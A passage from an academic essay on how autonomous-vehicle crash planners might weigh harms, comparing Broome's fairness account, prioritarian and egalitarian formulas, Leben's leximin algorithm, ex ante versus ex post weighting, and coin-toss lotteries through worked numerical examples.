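This follows from his theory of fairness. Broome holds that fairness requires people's claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength, and he says this idea gave him the account of equality in *Weighing Goods*. A claim, in his sense, is a duty owed to a particular person. Someone whose claim is satisfied less than in proportion to its strength suffers the unfairness personally, so it belongs among the harms to that person. *Treating Broome Fairly* emphasises that judgements of fairness are relational. A cyclist at level 2 beside two people at 10 may have a complaint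 of unfairness. If all three were at 2 and had equal claims, the cyclist would be just as badly injured but would have no such complaint.

Each person's good then has two parts,

*g*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the level in the table and *f*ᵢ is the harm of unfairness. The overall value is the sum of the *g*ᵢ. Seen in terms of the levels in the table, this value is not separable, because the cyclist's *f* depends on how the others fare. In terms of each person's complete good, it is still a plain sum. So Broome can give equality a value without giving up the theorem.

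This also changes the coin-toss argument in Harsanyi's proof. The proof treated the two tosses as equally good for each person, although only the second was certain to kill exactly one of them. If someone who dies while the other survives also suffers the harm of unfairness, the second toss is worse for both people, and the principle of personal good no longer implies that the tosses are equally good.

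The simplest way to apply the idea to the running example is to add a harm of unfairness, *f*, for the cyclist under braking only. Braking then scores 22 − *f* and edging over scores 21, so the choice changes once *f* is greater than 1. That threshold is an eighth of the cyclist's physical harm, so someone who believes that unfairness is a harm at all could plausibly accept a value of *f* above it.

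But edging over is not perfectly fair either, since it leaves the cyclist at 5 and the passenger at 6 while the oncoming driver stays at 10. To calculate more carefully, we need a rule for the size of the harm that unfairness does. Suppose that all three people have equal claims to avoid injury, and that anyone below the group's average suffers *k* units of unfairness per unit of shortfall. This rule is only an illustration and does not come from Broome. Under braking, the average is 7.33, so the cyclist falls short by 5.33. Under edging over, the average is 7, so the cyclist falls short by 2 and the passenger by 1.

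| Manoeuvre | Total shortfall | Total good, *k* = 0 | Total good, *k* = 0.5 | Total good, *k* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 5.33 | 22 | 19.33 | 15.33 |
| Edge over | 3 | 21 | 19.5 | 17.25 |
| Cross over | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Edging over becomes better than braking when *k* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. At that point the cyclist's harm of unfairness under braking is about 2.3 units, more than double what the simple version required. Crossing over becomes best when *k* exceeds 1. If the car edges over and the oncoming driver drops from 10 to 9, the shortfalls of the other two shrink by a third of a unit each. With *k* above 1.5, the formula would count this as an improvement, which would give a designer using it an unwelcome reason to hurt the driver.

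Because unfairness depends on claims as well as levels, the account can distinguish between cases that have identical levels, which no weighting of levels can do. Kauppinen's drunk students and lost marathon runners are such cases, but the students arguably had weaker claims because they had created the danger. Sven, the pedestrian on the footpath, would then suffer unfairness if the truck hit him to save the students. Hitting Sven causes 10 units of harm and hitting the three students causes 30, so for hitting Sven to be worse, his harm of unfairness would have to exceed 20, twice what he loses by dying. Someone who thinks the truck must not hit Sven probably believes he has a right that limits what may be done to reduce total harm, and adding unfairness to the total does not capture that right.

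The account also requires that a person can be harmed by something they never experience. A cyclist who dies at once never learns how the software made its choice. If only experiences could make a life go better or worse, the unfairness would not have harmed this cyclist. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, avoids the problem by denying that unfairness must be bad for someone to be bad at all. He considers undeserved inequality bad because it is unfair, and he rejects what he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one.

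A designer who agreed with Temkin could subtract the same amount for unfairness, and the car would drive in the same way. But if an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, the principle of personal good fails, and the theorem no longer justifies adding people's goods together. Broome keeps that justification, but it rules out less, because a designer with enough freedom to choose the *f* terms could represent almost any ranking as a sum. The account therefore depends on an independent theory of claims to determine when unfairness occurs and how much it matters.

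### Why Broome is not a prioritarian

Broome's sum differs from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. In his survey of utilitarianism, Broome explains that the priority view first applies a curve that rises ever more slowly to each person's well-being, and then adds the results. This gives the cyclist extra weight for being at level 2, whatever the other two people's levels are. The harm of unfairness, in contrast, depends on how the cyclist compares with the others.

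Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, questions whether prioritarianism is intelligible. The square-root rule shows the difficulty. Compared with braking, edging over raises the cyclist from 2 to 5 and lowers the passenger from 10 to 6. A prioritarian designer says that the cyclist's gain of 3 is smaller than the passenger's loss of 4 but matters more morally. A utilitarian designer who measures well-being by the square roots of those levels says that the cyclist's gain, 0.82, is larger than the passenger's loss, 0.71. Both designers choose edging over, and they would agree about every other list as well because they use the same formula.

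They disagree about whether the cyclist receives a small benefit with a large weight or a large benefit with an ordinary weight. This is a real disagreement only if the size of a benefit is a separate fact from how much it counts. Broome's account of quantities suggests that the size of a benefit just is how much it counts when weighed against other benefits. If so, the prioritarian has no separate weight to add.

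The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) replies on the prioritarians' behalf that the second scale has been rigged to match the moral ranking. It argues that a measure of well-being should be specified first and be plausible in its own right, and that the two rules can then rank distributions differently. This is correct, and it shows that the two formulas differ on any fixed scale, but prioritarians must still explain what makes one scale right. They cannot appeal to gambles without further argument, because under the theorem's premises a scale taken from gambles makes the plain total correct.

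In *Lessons from economics*, Broome presents this as a challenge rather than a refutation. He says that someone who already values equality and accepts the theorem's premises has by far the strongest argument for prioritarianism, because the premises imply separability. That person still has to explain how to measure well-being.

### Rabinowicz's reply

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argues that prioritarians can use gambles to measure well-being after all. In *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (2002), he recommends that they keep Bernoulli's hypothesis, by which a prospect is better for a person if it gives them more expected well-being. He thinks they should instead reject the premise that a prospect is better overall whenever it is better for everyone.

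His reason is that priority weights belong to morality, not prudence. When the cyclist considers only their own interests, a unit gained at level 2 is worth the same as a unit gained at level 9. The gain at level 2 gets extra weight only when someone judges the situation morally. Because the size of a benefit comes from the prudential judgement and its weight from the moral one, the two are distinct and Broome's difficulty disappears.

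This solution can rank a prospect above one that is better for everyone concerned. Suppose a first manoeuvre has an even chance of leaving the cyclist at 2 and the passenger at 10, or the reverse, while a second leaves both at 5.5 for certain. Each person's expected level is 6 under the first manoeuvre, so the first is better for both. But it is certain to leave one person at 2 and the other at 10, which scores 4.58 under the square-root rule. The second scores 4.69, so the rule ranks it higher.

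Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, accepts this implication. He would keep the principle of personal good for outcomes but drop it for uncertain prospects. For outcomes, the principle says that a list cannot be better if it is worse for everybody. Broome grants that his position is a coherent form of prioritarianism, but it would be hard to defend to road users. A manufacturer would have to tell the cyclist and the passenger that it had rejected a setting with better prospects for both of them because the result would be too unequal, and they might reasonably ask whom this helped.

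### Which weightings Broome could accept

A designer who cites Broome to justify a curve in a cost function has to say what the curve applies to. If it applies to well-being itself, as in the priority view, Broome's doubt remains until the designer supplies a measure of well-being that allows for the extra weight.

A utilitarian can, however, freely use a curve that converts injuries into well-being. If a second serious injury takes more from a person's life than the first did, the score should rise faster than the number of injuries. But Broome's criticism of the economists Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou applies here. They argued that because each extra pound benefits a person less as they get richer, moving money from rich to poor must increase total well-being. The premise is about one person, and the conclusion follows only if money affects everyone's well-being in the same way. Similarly,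 a curve showing how injuries worsen one person's life does not show that the cyclist's next injury would be worse than the passenger's first. The designer also has to assume that the curve is the same for both.

Broome's own account supports a separate term for unfairness, which would depend on how the people near the car fare relative to one another and on the strength of their claims. This term would make the cyclist's score depend on the passenger's, so the planner could no longer calculate each person's contribution separately and add them up.

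The addition theorem does not support applying a curve to the probability of injury. Its premises include expected utility theory for overall good, in which a 50 per cent chance of an outcome counts half as much as a certainty of it. Taking the square root of the probability would make that chance count 71 per cent as much.

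## Choosing between priority, equality and the worst-off person

A designer who wants the car to edge over needs a formula that ranks (5, 6, 10) above (2, 10, 10). The formula can give extra weight to people at low levels, subtract a penalty for inequality, or count only the worst-off person's level. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefansson place the plain total at one extreme and leximin at the other, with limited priority for the worse off in between.

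### The priority formula

Prioritarians put each person's well-being through a curve before adding. A standard choice of curve gives

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α).

At α = 1 this would divide by zero, so the formula becomes *V* = Σ ln *w*ᵢ. α is the degree of inequality aversion. At α = 0 the formula is the plain total, and at α = 0.5 it ranks lists in the same order as the sum of square roots. A small gain to someone at level *w* counts in proportion to 1/*w*^α. At α = 1 it counts five times as much at level 2 as at level 10, and at α = 2 it counts 25 times as much.

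Scores for different values of α are on different scales, so the table shows each manoeuvre as the level that would be equally good if all three people had it.

| Manoeuvre | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 7.33 | 6.65 | 5.85 | 4.29 | 2.63 |
| Edge over | 7.00 | 6.84 | 6.69 | 6.43 | 5.90 |
| Cross over | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Braking wins below an α of about 0.34, edging over wins from there to about 4.26, and crossing over wins above that. The middle range is wide because crossing over costs the oncoming driver 4 units to give the cyclist 1, and a cyclist at 5 is no longer very badly off. At the upper threshold, a small gain at level 2 would count more than 900 times as much as one at level 10. A designer can therefore be quite unsure about α and still be confident that the car should edge over. (Estimates of α from public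 judgements come later, and Broome's doubt about whether the extra weight is separate from the size of the benefit applies throughout.)

The thresholds depend on where the scale starts. If everyone's level were 10 units higher, braking would give (12, 20, 20) and edging over (15, 16, 20). The threshold between them would move from 0.34 to exactly 1, because 12 × 20 equals 15 × 16, even though the crash is the same. The starting point also affects how deaths are scored. If death is level 0 and α is 1 or more, any outcome with a death scores minus infinity, so one death scores the same as five. A designer has to keep α below 1 or put death at some level above 0, and that level will strongly affect the results.

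One advantage of setting α to exactly 1 is that each person's well-being can be measured in different units, provided that the zero points are fixed (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025, *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*). Adding logarithms ranks lists in the same order as multiplying the levels, and the products here are 200, 300 and 216. Halving the passenger's levels changes the products to 100, 150 and 108 but keeps their order. The same change made the plain total switch from braking to edging over.

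### A penalty for inequality

An egalitarian designer can start from the total and subtract a penalty for differences between people. The simplest version adds up the gaps between every pair and multiplies the sum by a weight β. Braking leaves gaps of 8, 8 and 0, which add up to 16. Edging over leaves gaps totalling 10, and crossing over leaves none. The scores are

- brake in lane: 22 − 16β
- edge over: 21 − 10β
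- cross over: 18

Edging over is best when β is between 1/6 and 0.3, and crossing over is best above that.

Unlike the plain total, the inequality penalty and the priority formula both meet the Pigou–Dalton condition, which favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people. In the earlier transfer from (2, 10, 10) to (5, 7, 10), the priority formula ranks the new list higher for any α above 0. The inequality penalty does the same for any β above 0, because the sum of the gaps falls from 16 to 10 while the total stays the same. Maximin also ranks the new list higher, but a transfer among people above the bottom, such as a move from (2, 6, 10) to (2, 8, 8), doesn't affect its ranking. Leximin favours both transfers.

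The condition covers only transfers that lose nothing on the way, and a car rarely gets to make one. The rules differ greatly in how large a loss to the passenger they accept for the cyclist's gain of 3:

| Rule | Largest loss to the passenger for the cyclist's gain of 3 |
|---|---|
| Plain total | 3 |
| Priority, α = 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Priority, α = 1 | 6 |
| Priority, α = 2 | 7.5 |
| Maximin | anything under 8 |

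At the high end, the passenger ends up much worse off than the cyclist. A manufacturer that says its planner meets the Pigou–Dalton condition has therefore said very little about what the planner would do to its passengers.

### Parfit's distinction

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a family with one healthy child and one disabled child. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, assigns numbers to the children's welfare, while warning that they suggest more precision than exists. In the city, the healthy child has a welfare of 20 and the disabled child 10. In the suburb, they have 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, but the priority formula ranks the city higher once α exceeds about 1.9.

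Nagel called moving to the city an egalitarian decision because helping the worse-off child is more urgent. Parfit doubts that equality is the reason, since the help would presumably be just as urgent if the child had no sibling. People at high altitudes would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, prioritarians care about how badly off a person is, regardless of whether anyone else is better off, whereas egalitarians care about the comparison itself.

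This changes how a car would drive. Suppose β is 0.12. With the oncoming driver at 10, braking scores 20.08 and edging over scores 19.80, so the car brakes. If the driver were at 3 under both manoeuvres, braking would score 13.08 and edging over would score 13.28, so the car would edge over. Under the priority formula, the driver adds the same amount to both scores, so cannot affect the choice.

Parfit also distinguishes telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself wherever it occurs, from deontic egalitarians, who object only to injustice in how people treat one another. He imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other, with half the people at 100 and half at 200, and asks whether it would be better if everyone were at 145. A deontic egalitarian sees no injustice in the divided world, since nobody brought the inequality about. A telic egalitarian can say that the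 inequality makes it worse. A prioritarian can also prefer everyone at 145, but because gains to the people at 100 count for more. At α = 1, the divided world is only as good as one with everyone at about 141, so everyone at 145 is better.

### The levelling-down objection

Suppose a car edging over could also clip the oncoming car. The cyclist and the passenger would end up as before, but the driver would fall from 10 to 6, changing the outcome from (5, 6, 10) to (5, 6, 6). The new outcome is much more equal, but it is better for nobody. If inequality is bad in itself, injuring the driver must be an improvement in at least one respect. Many people find this implication absurd, and Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection.

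With three people, the inequality penalty ranks the second outcome higher if β exceeds 0.5. With a smaller β, the second outcome ranks lower, but the reduction in inequality still offsets part of the driver's injury. At β = 0.25, the driver's 4 units of harm lower the score by only 2, because the smaller gaps between people offset the other 2. The priority formula never counts the injury as an improvement, whatever the value of α, because a loss to any person always lowers the score.

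Most egalitarians answer that they value other things besides equality. Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than one where everyone is, but denies that anyone should blind the sighted: "Equality is not all that matters." Parfit calls egalitarians Moderates if they think that a gain to some people always outweighs the resulting inequality when nobody loses. Moderates prefer half the population at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100. But they may prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, although the unequal outcome has a much larger total. Temkin (2003), in *Equality, priority or what?*, adds that priority is no substitute for equality, so a prioritarian who avoids the objection has given something up.

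Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection by saying that the cyclist has a claim to be raised towards the others' level, but no claim to have the others brought down. This view suits automated driving because the manufacturer's software produces the inequality. But it is hard to turn into a score, because it concerns both how well off people end up and how the software treats them. Broome could deny that nobody gains in this case, since the cyclist might suffer less unfairness once the driver is hurt too, but a manufacturer could hardly say that to the driver.

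Parfit thinks the objection has great force but is not decisive. It is more serious for a planner than for a political theory. A philosopher can say that levelling down is good in one respect but that nobody should ever do it. In a planner's cost function, that respect becomes a number that can change a close decision. Suppose β is 0.4 and the car can either edge over as before or reach (5.5, 6, 6). The car would choose the second option, injuring the driver by 4 units to spare the cyclist half a unit. The priority formula would make this choice only with an α of nearly 6. A later section covers how a planner could level down in practice.

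### Leben's algorithm

Under maximin the car crosses over, because the worst-off person is then at 6 instead of 5 or 2. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) turns this rule into a procedure for crashes. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action and picks the action that a self-interested person would accept from a fair bargaining position. The idea comes from Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they will be. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst position.

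The version in Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, works as follows:

1. Find the lowest value under each action.
2. Keep the action whose lowest value is highest.
3. If several actions tie, delete one copy of that value from each and start again with what remains.
4. If no values remain, choose at random.

This procedure is called leximin. Leben's earlier version deleted every copy of the tied value in step 3. He gave it up because it treated (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) as equally good, although the first list is better for one person and worse for nobody. When a vehicle must kill either one person or five, the earlier version chose at random, while leximin saves the five. The number of people therefore matters under leximin, but only when their losses are the same size.

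*How to Build a Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) applies the procedure to a car with one passenger and four pedestrians ahead. If the car slows down without swerving, each pedestrian has a 5 per cent chance of surviving and the passenger has a 99 per cent chance. If it swerves into a wall, each pedestrian has a 99 per cent chance and the passenger has a 1 per cent chance. The lowest chance of survival is 5 per cent if the car slows down and 1 per cent if it swerves, so the algorithm slows down. On average, 3.81 people die if the car slows down, compared with 1.03 if it swerves.

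### Keeling's objections

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2017) argues that we have reason to reject this answer. One problem is that no number of people can outweigh a small gain for the worst-off person. With 400 pedestrians in the road, the car would still slow down and kill about 380 of them, because the lowest chance of survival would be 5 per cent instead of 1. Similarly, if the oncoming vehicle in the running example were a coach with fifty people aboard, a maximin planner would injure all of them by 4 units each to spare the cyclist 1 unit. Under even a steep priority formula, far fewer people are enough to change the choice. At α = 5, the car crosses over when the oncoming car holds one person, but edges over when it holds two.

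Keeling also questions whether people in the bargaining position would choose maximin. Rawls's bargainers divide goods such as income and liberty, whereas Leben's choose between gambles, because they divide chances of survival. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people in Leben's case would have a 24 per cent chance of surviving if the car slowed down and 79 per cent if it swerved. It is hard to see why a self-interested person would choose the 24 per cent chance. Maximin also conflicts with an axiom behind Harsanyi's theorem, that a gain can outweigh a small enough chance of a bad outcome.

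Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, had made a similar point about everyday choices. A New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so someone following maximin would have to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

Leben replies that every moral rule has some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that people who did not know who they would be might favour maximin. The first point is true but does not help us choose between rules. The second is much harder to believe once those people know the survival figures, which the algorithm cannot work without.

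*Towards Just AI Systems* raises a different problem, which is that satisfying Rawls's maximin principle in each decision does not guarantee satisfying it overall. Suppose the same two commuters are involved in two crashes. In the first, the car can harm one commuter by 5 units or both by 4. In the second, it has the same choice with the commuters' positions reversed. Maximin requires harming both by 4 each time, so each commuter suffers 8 units in total. If the car had harmed only one commuter each time, each would have suffered 5.

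### Inequality aversion that varies with welfare

In all these rules, the strength of the weighting is fixed. For instance, dividing everyone's level by ten would not change how the priority formula ranks the three manoeuvres. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) proposes a rule that gives more weight to the worst off as overall welfare rises and less as it falls.

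The idea comes from medical triage. Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but in a disaster they switch to those most likely to survive. New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic, for example, are meant to save the most lives.

A simple rule that switches between maximising the average and maximin can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, which doubles a patient's chance of survival, and two patients whose chances without it are 10 and 50 per cent. The hospital maximises average survival in a crisis, defined as welfare below 40 per cent, and otherwise follows maximin. If it maximises the average, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and the average rises to 55 per cent, so there is no crisis and the hospital should have followed maximin. If it follows maximin, the weaker patient gets the ventilator and welfare, now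 measured by the lowest chance, is 20 per cent, so there is a crisis and the hospital should have maximised the average.

Echenique and colleagues solve this by requiring the welfare level that sets the rule to match the level the rule produces. In their main illustration, welfare *v* is a mixture of the average and the lowest level:

*v* = (1 − ρ) × average + ρ × lowest.

With a fixed ρ, this mixture would favour braking in the running example below 0.1, edging over from 0.1 to 0.5, and crossing over above 0.5. In the illustration, ρ equals *v* itself. Solving for *v* gives

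*v* = average / (1 + average − lowest).

The table applies this to the three manoeuvres, with levels rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Manoeuvre | Levels as given | All levels halved | All levels divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.478 | 0.289 | 0.0696 |
| Edge over | 0.583 | 0.318 | 0.0686 |
| Cross over | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.0600 |

The same proportions lead to three different choices. At the original levels the car protects the worst-off person, and at a tenth of those levels it maximises total welfare.

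The central axiom, increasing inequality aversion, concerns comparisons between an unequal list and one in which everybody has the same level. If the unequal list is better, it must still be better when every level in both lists shrinks by the same proportion. The other axioms are more technical:

- Raising everyone's level makes a list better.
- Small changes in levels do not make the ranking jump.
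- If two lists are each better than some equal list, so is any average of the two.
- Averaging an unequal list with an equal list that is just as good gives a third list that is also just as good.

Echenique and colleagues prove that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when it scores each list by its lowest weighted average across a set of possible weights, and this set expands as welfare rises. They also study the reverse axiom, under which concern for the worst off grows as welfare falls. The reverse axiom could describe a vaccination programme that first protects the most vulnerable people and later aims for efficiency.

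The axioms do not determine whether a car designer should give the worst-off person more or less priority in a crisis. The triage argument supports less, because a scarce ventilator may do little good for the weakest patient, just as a swerve can do little good for a cyclist. But "welfare" in this theory means the welfare of a whole society, which one crash hardly changes, so a planner using it would in effect have a fixed ρ. A planner that used only the welfare of the people near the car would give the worst-off person the least priority in the most severe crashes, which many supporters of priority weighting would reject.

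### What speaks for each form in a crash rule

The priority formula is the easiest to put in a planner, because it is separable and harming someone never improves the score. A regulator can also publish α as a single number and let road users debate it. The difficulty with zero is manageable if α stays below 1. In the running example, a designer who wants the car to edge over can still choose any α from 0.34 up to that limit.

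A penalty for inequality accounts for the cyclist's complaint that the others were unharmed, which the priority formula leaves out. The penalty seems better suited to reviewing a fleet than to steering a car. A reviewer who finds that cyclists bear most of a fleet's harm can ask the manufacturer to make cycling safer, whereas a planner in an emergency might be able to reduce the inequality only by injuring somebody else.

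Maximin needs no α and no exchange rate between one person's losses and another's. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) derives a similar standard from Rawls: everyone should get as much safety as is compatible with the safety of others, and differences in safety should benefit those most at risk. Leben predicts that a planner following the plain total would have fewer collisions overall, while a maximin planner might have fewer fatal ones. Fewer fatal collisions would be a strong point in maximin's favour, but this is still a prediction, which Leben proposes testing in simulations with millions of interactions.

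Maximin also relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. In the case with four pedestrians, swapping the 5 per cent and 1 per cent figures reverses the decision, and no current injury model can reliably distinguish such chances. Geisslinger and colleagues use maximin only as one term among several, where it limits the greatest possible harm regardless of its probability. Leximin could also serve as a tie-breaker. If the weighted scores of two paths differ by less than the margin of error, choosing the path that is better for the worst-off person has little downside, and the designer can give anyone who is hurt a reason for the choice.

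## Weighting harms that are only probable

The comparisons so far treated the result of each manoeuvre as known. A real planner has only probabilities, so a designer who has chosen a curve for the priority formula must also choose when to apply it. Ex ante weighting averages each person's well-being over the possible outcomes, then applies the curve to that average. Ex post weighting applies the curve to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, then averages the results.

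### Before or after averaging

Suppose the car can either pass close to a cyclist, with a 10 per cent chance of a collision that reduces the cyclist's welfare by 8 units, or brake so sharply that its passenger is certain to lose 0.9 units. Both people start at 10, and the designer uses the square-root curve. The table shows how much each manoeuvre lowers the score.

| Method | Pass the cyclist | Brake sharply | Choice |
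|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 0.9 | Pass |
| Ex ante weighting | √10 − √9.2 = 0.129 | √10 − √9.1 = 0.146 | Pass |
| Ex post weighting | 0.1 × (√10 − √2) = 0.175 | √10 − √9.1 = 0.146 | Brake |

Both methods give the passenger's loss the same score because it is certain, but they score the cyclist's risk differently. Ex ante weighting uses the cyclist's expected welfare of 9.2, which is high, so it gives the risk little extra weight. Ex post weighting gives extra weight to the one case in ten that leaves the cyclist at 2, because that level is so low.

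With ex post weighting, the car brakes as long as the passenger's loss is below 1.075, but with ex ante weighting it stops braking once that loss exceeds 0.8. The plain total gives the same 0.8 threshold, so applying the curve ex ante gives the cyclist no extra protection in this case.

Applying the square-root curve ex ante gives the cyclist's injury little extra weight in ordinary driving, where most probabilities are far below 10 per cent. At a collision risk of one in a thousand, the cyclist's expected level is 9.992, where the curve is almost as steep as at 10. Applying the curve ex post gives each unit of the cyclist's injury 38 per cent more weight than a unit of a trivial loss, however unlikely the collision. A manufacturer that applied the curve ex ante could therefore truthfully say that its software gives priority to the worse off, even though its cars would drive almost the same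 way without that priority.

Each method also has an awkward case. As the discussion of Rabinowicz showed, ex post weighting prefers leaving two people at 5.5 for certain to an even gamble that leaves one at 2 and the other at 10, although the gamble gives each of them better prospects. Ex ante weighting favours the gamble, by 4.90 to 4.69. But either result of the gamble scores only 4.58 on the same curve, so a designer who chooses it knows in advance that the outcome will score lower than the certain option. The plain total avoids both problems, as expected from Harsanyi's premises.

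Supporters of ex post weighting can reply, drawing on Broome's doubt about Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a gamble may be worse for a person than getting its average outcome for certain. If a 10 per cent chance of losing 8 is as bad for the cyclist as a certain loss of 1.075, ex post weighting describes the cyclist's interests correctly. But then the curve represents caution about risk, and the designer can no longer present it as special concern for the worse off.

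Another difficulty with ex ante weighting is that the probabilities depend on who estimates them. The 10 per cent may reflect only what the car's sensors fail to pick up. A car with better sensors might detect that the cyclist is about to wobble, and would then calculate the cyclist's expected level as 2. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that even two road users in the same encounter can face different risks, partly because each may be more or less uncertain about what the other will do.

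The Munich planner has a term that penalises differences in risk between road users. Geisslinger and colleagues added it so that the planner would not achieve a low overall risk by exposing one person to an exceptionally high risk. The term is an ex ante measure, because each person's risk is a probability multiplied by a harm. A 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.8 and an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.1 both enter the term as 0.08.

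### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem with an example. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) retells it. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If either outcome is equally good, Harsanyi's premises imply that the toss is no better than giving the good to A. Yet many people think the toss is better, because it gives B a fair chance.

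Suppose a car must hit one of two cyclists, who would be equally badly injured. The outcomes are (2, 10) if it hits the first and (10, 2) if it hits the second. The car can follow a fixed rule that hits the first cyclist, or it can choose by a fair coin toss. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace the conflict to a premise called State Dominance, under which one option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however the uncertainty resolves. On heads, the car hits the first cyclist, as it would under the fixed rule. On tails, it hits the second, which is equally bad, so the toss cannot be better. Ex post weighting gives the same result, scoring both options 4.58, whereas ex ante weighting scores the toss 4.90 and the fixed rule 4.58.

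Harsanyi had two replies. One was that if a toss is fairer than simply choosing A, it must still be fairer after the coin has picked A, so the government should toss again, and so on for ever. Epstein and Segal answer that the first toss changes the situation, because B has had a chance and no longer has an equal right to the good. This matters for software because the planner scores its options again at every time step. If it applied ex ante weighting each time, another toss would score better just after the first, because the car would then be heading for a known victim. An engineer who wanted a coin toss would have to make the planner store the result and follow it at later steps.

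Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". In traffic, if pure luck determines which cyclist is on the left, a rule that always hits the one on the left gives neither cyclist worse prospects beforehand. Epstein and Segal largely accept this, and say that adding a second lottery may even make things worse when a natural one has already taken place. The argument seems right for a single crash between similar road users, where it removes most of the need for the software to choose at random, but it fails when the same kind of person is always on the left.

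Epstein and Segal also show what form a formula must take to favour the toss. They replace the premise that causes the trouble with two others. The first is that if two prospects are equally good, a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse. The second is that if some people would do better under one of these prospects and others under the other, an even chance of each is better than either. Together with Harsanyi's other conditions, these premises imply that overall value is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One such function is the sum of pairwise products from the discussion of separability, applied to expected levels. The fixed rule then scores 2 × 10 = 20 and the toss 6 × 6 = 36. The drawback is that the planner must again consider people whom its choice does not affect.

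Broome keeps State Dominance by describing the outcomes more fully. If the car hits a cyclist without a fair procedure, the cyclist suffers unfairness as well as injury, so the two ways of reaching (2, 10) are not equally good. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but think it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes. They prefer to count chances as goods in their own right. A 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. Similarly, if a 50% chance of escape were worth 4.5 of the 8 units at stake, the toss would give the two cyclists 9 units in total, compared with 8 under the fixed rule, so even a utilitarian would toss.

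The losing cyclist seems to gain nothing from this, since the injury is the same with or without a toss. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, argues against Diamond, Broome and many others that fairness applies directly only to what happens to people, so equalising their chances has no value in itself. On that view a coin toss can still be useful because it prevents favouritism. At the trial of a seaman who had helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat in 1841, Judge Baldwin gave this as one reason for drawing lots.

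### Claims and lotteries

According to Broome, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Christian Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out how this theory makes a coin toss fair, but only partly. Two cyclists with equal claims not to be hit should receive equal treatment, so missing both would be perfectly fair, and so would hitting both. If the car has to hit at least one, hitting both is obviously wrong, so the car ought to be somewhat unfair. A toss gives the cyclists the same chance, but only one gets hurt, so it is less fair than hitting both, though fairer than a fixed choice.

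In this theory, a claim requires both that it be satisfied and that it be satisfied in proportion to its strength. Fairness is only the second requirement, and other considerations can outweigh it. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, applies this to a choice between saving five people and saving one. He thinks that only a coin toss would be fair, but that one should save the five without a toss because the greater good overrides fairness. He would therefore agree with Taurek about what is fair in the case of the lorry with failed brakes, but disagree about what the lorry should do.

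When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a weighted lottery, in which the stronger claim gets the better chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this implausible because, if one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger, nobody should run a lottery that gives the second person even one chance in a thousand. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery here, because a lottery also risks an unfair result. If the strengths of the claims are 51 to 49, ignoring the weaker claim denies that person a nearly even chance, so a lottery is fairer. If they are 90 to 10, it would be more unfair for the weaker claim to win than to be ignored.

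This reading is sensible, but it relies on judgement to decide when a lottery stops being fair, and a programmer would need a number. In the case of the two motorcyclists, much depends on the strength of their claims. If wearing a helmet does not weaken a rider's claim not to be hit, the two claims are equal and there is a case for a coin toss, even though it would cause more harm on average than always hitting the helmeted rider.

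### What people think of a machine that tosses a coin

Unlike a human driver, software can instantly make a truly random choice and keep a record for investigators. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) tested whether people would want software to choose randomly.

Bodenschatz and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with students at a German university, who did a tedious task for about €8.70 each. A randomly chosen member of each group of four then decided whether one particular colleague or the other two would lose their pay, or left the decision to an even draw. On average, 1.5 people lost their pay under the draw, compared with one if the decider picked the single colleague. Even so, 46 per cent of the 50 deciders chose the draw, and 48 per cent picked the single colleague. In a version without real money, 34.6 per cent of 52 chose the draw.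 The researchers conclude that randomising appeals more when the stakes are real, but the gap amounts to only five people, too few to show much.

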